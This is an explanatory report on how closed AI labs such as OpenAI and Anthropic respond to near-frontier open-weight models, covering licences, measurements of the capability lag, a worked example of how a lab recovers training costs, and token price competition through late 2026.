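# How closed AI labs respond to near-frontier open-weight models

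## What open weights are and how a closed lab earns from its lead

Closed AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on computers they control and sell access to them. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run, and by 2026 the best of these were only months behind the best private ones. Closed labs have responded by cutting prices, releasing free models of their own, building products that tie customers to one supplier, defending their models against copying, campaigning for new laws and limiting who may use their strongest systems. Whether such a response is profitable depends on how a closed lab makes its money and on what a rival gives away by publishing a model.

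### Weights, data and code

A language model is a mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the output is useful. A company that has the weights can run the model on its own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. The files can be huge. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, the download was 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

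Nobody can take back an open-weight release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that this matters for safety, because people can copy the files indefinitely and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards at little cost. It also matters commercially. If Moonshot AI went out of business, K3 would stay in circulation and closed labs would still have to price against it.

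The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Customers use the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model for a fee. The developer can change the price, update the model, turn a customer away or retire the model.

Strictly, an open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that others can reproduce it, as Lambert's Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) explains. People often use the term for any downloadable model, but few models meet the strict definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. Fully open models include OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and SmolLM,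 from Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open models. Their main users are researchers. The Nemotron models from the chip maker Nvidia are partly open, with much but not all of their training data published.

The missing data makes little difference to a closed lab's revenue. A customer who wants to stop paying for an API needs working weights, the hardware to run them and permission to use them. Few customers own hardware that can hold a model the size of K3, so most would pay a cloud company to run it. The licence determines what that company owes the developer.

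### Licences

The simplest licences are permissive ones borrowed from software. Under the MIT licence, anyone may use, change, resell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 gives much the same freedom. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. OpenMDW, a newer permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, covers weights, data and code together. A cloud company can host a model under any of these licences without paying its developer.

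Some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 had more restrictive licences than earlier models. Moonshot AI released its earlier K2 model under a modified MIT licence with one added requirement, that very large products display the model's name. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page keeps that requirement for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It also adds a rule for "model as a service" businesses, which give outsiders direct use of the model with real control over its inputs or settings. A firm that runs such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if the firm and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in total over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to K3. The rule does not cover a company's internal use or products that merely have the model built into a feature.

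The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The low threshold looks deliberate, because Moonshot AI gives the model away to companies that run it for themselves and charges those that would compete with its own API.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, set a much higher threshold for GLM-5.3, which it published on 25 August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release, the licence matches the MIT licence nearly word for word except for one clause. Under that clause, a model-as-a-service firm with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must first pass a security review, whose scope and method Z.ai decides. This applies to the giant cloud companies and hardly anyone else. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence, and by 2 September users had downloaded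 it about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the full model.

Other developers forbid certain uses, as Meta does for its Llama and Muse models. It is doubtful that any of these conditions constrains users much. Lambert says that the naming requirements have mostly not been followed and that courts have tested few of the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite the licence's ban. A revenue threshold is probably easier to enforce than a ban on misuse, because a cloud company that sells K3 has to advertise it.

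### Who builds which kind

OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. In the ranking that Mozilla reproduced from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. The Chinese developers of open-weight models include Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. Developers outside China include Nvidia, the French company Mistral, and American startups such as Reflection and Poolside.

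Some companies release both open and closed models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and Google publishes the Gemma family, but both keep their flagship models closed. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company also planned to open the larger Muse Spark 1.2. "Closed lab" therefore refers to a company that keeps its best model closed, even if it releases others openly.

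Companies can give a model away and still earn money from services built around it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists hosting, adapting models for particular customers and building agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks of many steps). The sums are modest so far. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Some publishers have little need to earn anything from the model itself. Lambert mentions the old strategy of making the complement of one's own product cheap. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, and the less companies spend on models, the more they have left for the chips to run them on. Such a competitor is hard for a closed lab to outlast because it can keep releasing models that would never pay for themselves.

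### A large bill and a short time to pay it

A lab pays to train a model before making any sales from it, and the training cost is the same however many customers the model serves. Running the model, called inference, adds a cost for every request. The lab has to recover the training cost from its margin, which is the revenue left after paying for inference. From figures reported by The Information, Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, in a year when its revenue was about $4.5 billion.

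A lab's margin on a model is best while the model is at the frontier, the level of the best models publicly available at the time. In a June 2026 essay excerpted by Willison (2026), the policy writer Dean W. Ball argued that labs recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release. After that, Ball wrote, the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and "margins compress". Ball was objecting to government limits on who could buy new models, and so had a reason to stress how short this period is.

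Independent evidence supports the claim, at least for one model. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August to December 2025. OpenAI's finances are known only for the company as a whole, so the estimate covers all its products. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of roughly $2 billion. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho concede that the comparison is rough, since research can't be cleanly divided between models and some of the work behind GPT-5 will have gone into its successors. But the gap is wide, and it fits their description of frontier models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure".

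Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, cut GPT-5's lead short. A lab can lose its lead to another closed lab before any open-weight model arrives, but closed and open-weight rivals affect its profit margin differently. Google has to recover its own training costs, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that a market with only a few sellers often stays very profitable because customers have few alternatives. Any cloud company may host a model released under a permissive licence, and hosts can undercut one another until the price is not far above the cost of running it. A licence like K3's weakens this competition, since most hosts must first reach an agreement with Moonshot AI. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues more broadly that when several models are about equally capable, most of the value they create goes to users and little of it to the labs.

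Anthropic's 2026 finances are hard to reconcile with the more pessimistic views of closed labs' business. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when it made its first operating profit, and that press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that open-weight models were only about four months behind during this growth.

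So a lab can make money with rivals close behind it, at least while demand grows this fast. Company-wide totals don't show how much an individual model earned once cheaper equivalents existed, and rapid growth could hide a steep fall in those earnings. Fixed costs also keep growing. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel and will owe even if it loses its lead.

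### A worked example

The figures here are invented, and chosen to keep the sums easy. A lab spends $3 billion to train a model and sells it for twelve months. While the model is ahead of anything a customer could get more cheaply elsewhere, it brings in a margin of $500 million a month. After a rival catches up, the margin drops to $100 million a month. If the lead lasts *L* months, the profit over the model's life, in millions of dollars, is

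500 × *L* + 100 × (12 − *L*) − 3,000 = 400 × *L* − 1,800

| Lead | Margin while ahead | Margin afterwards | Training cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $2,000m | $800m | $3,000m | loss of $200m |
| 4.5 months | $2,250m | $750m | $3,000m | break-even |
| 6 months | $3,000m | $600m | $3,000m | profit of $600m |

Extending the lead by two months turns a loss of $200 million into a profit of $600 million. Each additional month ahead is worth $400 million, the difference between the two monthly margins. A lab will pay more to stay ahead when that difference is larger.

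A closed lab's margins fall gradually after a rival publishes its weights, because some customers switch at once, some wait for their contracts to end, and some never test the alternative. *L* should therefore measure the time until customers leave. That may be much longer than the lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's capability. It may also be shorter, if buyers decide that an older, cheaper model is good enough.

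### What a lab can change

The lab with the four-month lead and the $200 million loss has five broad options, and they affect different numbers.

The lab can try to lengthen its lead, and another half a month would let it break even. One way is to speed up its research, which is worthwhile if it costs less than $400 million for each month of lead gained. The other is to slow its competitors, for instance by stopping them from distilling its model, which means training their own models on its answers. Selling the model only to a few customers might help prevent distillation, but each month in which restricted sales bring in $100 million instead of $500 million loses the lab $400 million, as much as a month of lead is worth.

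The lab can also accept that rivals will catch up and protect the margin it earns after they do. If eight months remain, raising that margin from $100 million to $125 million a month is enough to offset the loss. This is the argument for bundling, which means selling two goods together or on better terms together than apart. A programmer whose daily tools depend on one lab's model has a reason to keep using it after an equally good model appears at a lower price.

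A lab that cuts prices earns a lower margin on each sale and hopes to make up for it through extra sales or by keeping customers who would otherwise have left. During the lead, a cut that takes the monthly margin from $500 million to $450 million doubles the loss unless it brings in enough new business. After the lead ends, the lab has to compare a cut with what would happen without one. If holding the old price would drive every customer away and reduce the later margin to zero, the lab would lose $1 billion over the model's life. A cut that preserved $60 million a month of that margin would reduce the loss to $520 million.

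By this calculation, releasing an open model of its own appears to reduce a closed lab's earnings. The lab pays to train a second model, and the free model may take customers from its cheaper paid products, which would lower the later margin. The $500 million is safe as long as the free model is clearly weaker than the flagship. Any gain has to come from sources this calculation leaves out: developers who learn the lab's tools and later buy the flagship, sales of some other product, or business that would otherwise have gone to a competitor's open model.

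The last option is to change the rules, which can affect almost any of the numbers. Export controls, government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, can keep advanced chips from Chinese developers and so lengthen the lead. Restrictions on using Chinese models would leave customers with fewer alternatives and keep the later margin higher. Safety requirements raise costs for every developer they cover, and may be hardest to meet for those with the least money or those who cannot control a model after publishing it. These effects lead to charges of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates. Brookings lists this among the dangers of a market with only a few closed providers.

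New rules can also cost a closed lab a lot of money. Suppose a mandatory review delays the model's release by a month, but the rival arrives and the model retires on the original dates. The lab then has three months before the rival arrives instead of four, and its loss grows from $200 million to $700 million. Ball complained in June 2026 that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which a lab can recover what it spent.

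## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A closed lab can start estimating how long it can charge a premium from how far open-weight models trail its own, since few customers will leave for a model that can't yet do the same work. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Some of that variation is real, because open-weight developers catch up faster at some kinds of work than at others. The rest comes from different ways of measuring the lag.

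### How to calculate a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and finding the first closed model that scored as high. The lag is the time between that closed model's release and the day the open model's weights were published. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis that puts several years of models on one scale. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

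A gap in points is the difference in score between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on a single date. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model.

Measuring how far a model trails in months can give quite a different impression from measuring it in points. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with a score of 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that same month, scored 60. A big closed release like this can add many points to the gap in a day without changing the lag in months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models"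 at cybersecurity, which is also compatible with a short lag.

### General capability

The research group Epoch AI has estimated the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, it estimated that the lag had averaged about three months, or 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated an average of four months for the year so far, or 8 points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These estimates do not establish that the lag grew, because the unrounded 2025 figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the 2025 study averaged over levels of capability while the 2026 study averaged over days.

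The definition of catching up matters more. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI accepts a statistical tie. In the 2026 study, it re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It used a generous threshold, counting an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If the open-weight model's score must be higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

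By 1 September 2026, the gap had narrowed to 5 ECI points, according to Mozilla. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the record at 169, according to Epoch AI, which then reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November, a rise as large as the whole September gap. The closed record was about 159 in late April, so it rose by roughly two points a month, about twice the pace of the preceding eight months. At that pace, an open-weight developer that stays the same number of months behind trails by about twice as many points. The comparison is rough because scores change as new results come in. For example, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 to 147 between the two lag studies.

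An average also hides how much the lead varies. When Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro in late October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 came out within three weeks. After each open-weight release, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. This explains part of the difference between Raschka's figures, which he mostly takes on release day, and a daily average. If open-weight models arrive three months behind and a better one appears every two months, the lag climbs from three months to five before each release and averages four.

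Mozilla reached a similar figure from the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by the time a skilled person would need for them, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 that length is about 12 hours. Mozilla's fit to METR's data gives a lag of 4.4 months. In the same fit the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a factor of

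2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, the best open-weight model can manage one of about seven hours. Mozilla's fit also shows the length of task that open-weight models can manage doubling every 3.9 months. If the open and closed trends both continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla describes its computation as a simplified reproduction, which is a weak basis for that forecast.

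### Public and private tests

Developers can train for a public benchmark by using tasks that closely resemble its questions, and the questions themselves may end up in the training data. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do more of this, because their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret.

Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 reached a given score four to six months after closed models when the questions were public, and eight to ten months after when they were private. Each lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold, such as 40% on a benchmark, and the first open-weight model passing it. The figures exclude thresholds that no open-weight model has passed, so they leave out the leads that closed labs still hold.

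The estimate of an eight-to-ten-month lag may be somewhat too high. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer and use another company's servers instead, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could inflate closed models' scores. But these problems would have to be severe to explain a lag nearly twice as long, and training for the test probably explains more of the difference.

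### Is the lag shrinking?

In the threshold timings, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model, and has grown since. yaroslavvb instead found that the lag peaked at almost 10 months in December 2024 and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, also find that the lag is shrinking. They divide language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because developers eventually master any benchmark and it no longer distinguishes between models. They then measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed models of each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the era of reasoning models in September 2024. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8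 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues describe the catch-up time as halving with each era, but the drop from 8.5 months to 6 is only about 30%, and three eras is a small sample.

Researchers can disagree about the trend because they disagree by months about individual models.

| Open-weight model | Raschka's count at release | A different count |
|---|---|---|
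| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days behind | Level with the best closed model, according to Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days behind | Still short of o1-preview, which an update matched in May, according to Cloutier and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days behind | Ahead of Claude Fable 5, then 48 days old, according to Cloutier and colleagues |

The lag estimates differ because of the tie rule for Llama 3.1 and the choice of benchmarks for the other two. R1's 130-day lag runs from the day OpenAI released o1-preview, so DeepSeek caught up with that model in a little over four months on one set of tests and took twice as long on another.

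### Cybersecurity

Governments test models' hacking ability closely because the lag is how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking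 skill or the general ability to stay on course through a long task.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Epoch AI lists GLM-5.3 at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but cautions that some scores rest on only a few tests. Barry counted back from October, whereas AISI compares release dates. Counting from GLM-5.3's release on 25 August gives a lag of roughly four to six months, which is closer to AISI's estimate. In points, however, GLM-5.3 was well behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 171.

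Open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate how soon open-weight models would repeat two unusually large jumps in hacking ability, which Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". They meant that these models could also build complete attacks without human help, but GLM-5.3 still scored five points lower than Mythos Preview on the cybersecurity index.

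AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is better evidence, because AISI doesn't sell models. On three new simulated networks, AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot AI had deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so the company may have been closer to the frontier than the test could show.

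### Models that closed labs hold back

Most of these figures are measured from the date a closed model goes on sale. The lab may have had the model for months by then, and it may have a better one that it doesn't sell. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, so it warns that its estimate of the gap may be too short.

Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind Fable 5 when its weights came out on 1 December, by Raschka's count. Measured from the assumed end of Mythos's training, the gap would be 289 days. A fair comparison would subtract the time between Ergo's training and its release, which was probably shorter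 than Anthropic's delay. Closed labs also waited a long time in 2023, so Cloutier and colleagues doubt that such delays explain why open-weight models now catch up faster.

The public release date is the right one to use for a lab's revenue, because a lab earns no margin on a model that nobody can buy. A hidden lead still has some commercial value, since the lab can use the unreleased model in its own research or keep it ready to release when a rival catches up.

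### Performance on paid work

The evidence is patchier for finished work, which is what customers pay for. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks such as those done by analysts and other office workers. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, a lead of that size means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. DeepSeek V4-Pro also trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on long documents, retrieving 41% of the facts scattered through a text of about a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with Gemini's 89%. But K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of code for websites and user interfaces, in which developers vote without knowing which model wrote the code.

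Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and about as much background as a new employee would get. None met its standards reliably. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. At SemiAnalysis, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although K3 scores higher on the benchmarks they chose. They attribute this partly to the tools Anthropic has built around its model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. These accounts come from two research organisations, but they are consistent with the private benchmark results.

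Many buyers don't need the best model, though. Cloutier and colleagues think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Token counts show heavy use but don't measure the value of the work.

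Capability may not be the main thing keeping other customers from using open models. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 17% complained that open models performed too poorly, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance. A closed lab can keep customers who have these concerns for some time after an open-weight model matches its own.

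### What a closed lab can infer about its lead

No one can measure the length of Fable 5.2's lead until an open-weight model matches it. The leading open-weight models that Raschka lists trailed closed models by 64 to 130 days at release. If that pattern holds, an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2 on general benchmarks between January and March 2027.

How many customers leave at that point depends on what they require. Epoch AI's average lag is four months if a tie counts as catching up and six if the open model has to win. In the worked example, those two months were the difference between a loss and a profit. The four-month figure suits customers who will take the cheaper model as soon as they can't reliably tell the difference, while six months is closer for those who want to see it win first.

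Judging by private benchmarks, a closed lab probably has a longer lead over open-weight models among buyers of long or unusual professional work. It probably also has a longer lead among buyers who won't use Chinese models, since on 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind closed models, while K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. For website and interface code, a lab should assume a much shorter lead, because K3 topped that ranking from its debut.

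## Price competition after DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) rated R1 on a par with OpenAI's o1 in its release note. The MIT licence let anyone host R1, and DeepSeek also allowed customers to train other models on R1's answers. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $2.19 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). OpenAI's prices for o1, as VentureBeat reported, were $15 and $60, about 27 times as high.

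### Cheaper models in 2025

Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 93% less than o1 but twice as much as R1. Free ChatGPT users could also use it. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, so R1 could have influenced at most its price and the decision to offer it free. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3, the successor to o1, by 80%, to $2 for input and $8 for output.

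Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap general model, on 5 February 2025. On 25 March it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers could use for free within limits. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) lists the paid version at $1.25 per million input tokens, while Anthropic charged $3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers competed on price mainly by releasing new models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked 358 model versions weekly on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many developers. List prices of models already on sale barely moved in the eight weeks after R1's release. From early 2024 to October 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year. The average price of models already on sale fell by 14% a year, but rose by about 11% when weighted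 by usage. Buyers paid less by moving to newer models, so a lab that left an old model's price unchanged could lose customers to them.

Prices were also falling quickly before R1. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculated that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that the trend changed in May 2024, eight months before R1. Du attributes the later fall to competition, which fits the paper's finding that market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years on a standard index where 10,000 means a monopoly. But the statistical test behind the May 2024 date can only detect when a trend changed, so it doesn't rule out that cheaper computing also contributed.

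### Why an open model's price tends towards the cost of computing

Hosts of an open-weight model can undercut one another because they sell the same product and none of them has to recover the cost of training it. Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating R1's training cost. Epoch AI found this suspicion implausible, but other hosts could ignore that cost whether or not DeepSeek had understated it.

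DeepSeek faced this competition itself when it raised its prices in August 2026. On 5 August, *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) reported a price of $0.28 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, DeepSeek's small model. By early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed $0.66, and $1.32 during business hours in Beijing. Mozilla called this the first list-price rise for an open model. But DeepSeek couldn't make other hosts raise their prices too. Doubleword, a company that mainly runs delayed jobs, offered the same model in real time, with limited capacity, for $0.18.

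This pressure seems weaker for larger models. DeepSeek launched its bigger model, V4 Pro, in April at $3.48 per million output tokens, as Willison noted. It later cut the price to $0.87, then raised it in August to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives a real-time price of $3.96, the same as DeepSeek's peak price. Doubleword sells Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for $3 and $15, which is no cheaper than buying it from Moonshot AI. One reason is probably that larger models need more hardware. V4 Flash fits on two Nvidia H200 chips, while Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, according to SemiAnalysis. K3's licence also limits who can host it.

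Sellers of a closed model do not compete on price in this way. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), OpenAI's flagship cost $8 and $40 in November 2026 from OpenAI, Amazon or Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft charged 10% more for processing in the United States.

### Prices in late 2026

OpenAI made its deepest cuts in 2026 to its cheapest models. On 30 July, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6 Luna, it lowered the model's price by roughly 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. OpenAI credited more efficient systems, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. In August OpenAI cut the price of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20% for three months but left subscription prices unchanged, Outlook Business reported, citing Reuters. On 22 September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half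 the price of their predecessors or less. Luna's input price fell to $0.10, from about $1 before the July cut. OpenAI told Franzen that the new prices were permanent (*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026).

Flagship prices fell later and by less. Anthropic kept the base price of Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 in September, though it lowered some users' costs in other ways, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Astra. In November both companies priced their next models at $8 and $40. Moonshot AI had just published the weights of K3.1 Pro, but the two labs were also competing with each other, and the timing fits either explanation.

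The table shows list prices per million tokens from September to November 2026. The last column assumes nine input tokens for every output token, a ratio that the investor Tunguz (2026) uses to compare models.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $11.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $11.20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $4.20 |
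| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $2.80 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | Closed | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Open | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.14 |

Open models are no longer always cheaper than closed ones. K3 costs less than half as much as the closed flagships but 50% more than GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5, and Luna, also closed, costs less than DeepSeek. However, Google plans to double the price of its closed model Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027.

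### What a finished task costs

The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies between models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had the same list price. Artificial Analysis found that Astra nonetheless matched Fable 5's score on a set of coding tasks at less than half the cost per task (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The same effect can cancel out an open model's lower price. Suppose a developer gives one bug to both Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.2, and each model reads 100,000 tokens of code. Fable 5.2 writes 20,000 tokens before it has a fix, and K3 writes 100,000. The token counts are invented, but the prices are those in the table:

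Kimi K3: 0.1 × $3 + 0.1 × $15 = $1.80

Claude Fable 5.2: 0.1 × $8 + 0.02 × $40 = $1.60

K3 costs more here, even though its tokens are less than half the price. If it needed only 20,000 output tokens, as Fable 5.2 did, the fix would cost $0.60. K3 stays cheaper until it writes about 87,000 tokens, more than four times as many as Fable 5.2. Tokens from failed attempts count toward that total, because the customer pays for them too.

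Discounts for cached text complicate the comparison further. A coding agent resends much of the same material at each step, and developers charge far less for text their servers have recently processed. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists cached prices of $0.003 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $0.01 for GPT-6 Luna. A task with a million cached tokens, 20,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost 1.2 cents with DeepSeek off-peak and 1.7 cents with Luna, even though Luna's other prices are lower. Yotta Labs sells access to open models, but these are published prices.

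A lab can keep its list price and still make its model cheaper to use by reducing the number of output tokens each task needs. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 partly this way in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promising better results from fewer output tokens.

### Who uses the cheaper models

Open models handle much of the traffic on OpenRouter. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google in requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

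OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing one name in their code. Many are developers of coding tools and other applications, and Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's buyers as the segment most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere, and the figures exclude everyone who uses a lab's own app, such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter traffic is therefore useful for detecting early switching but doesn't represent the whole market well.

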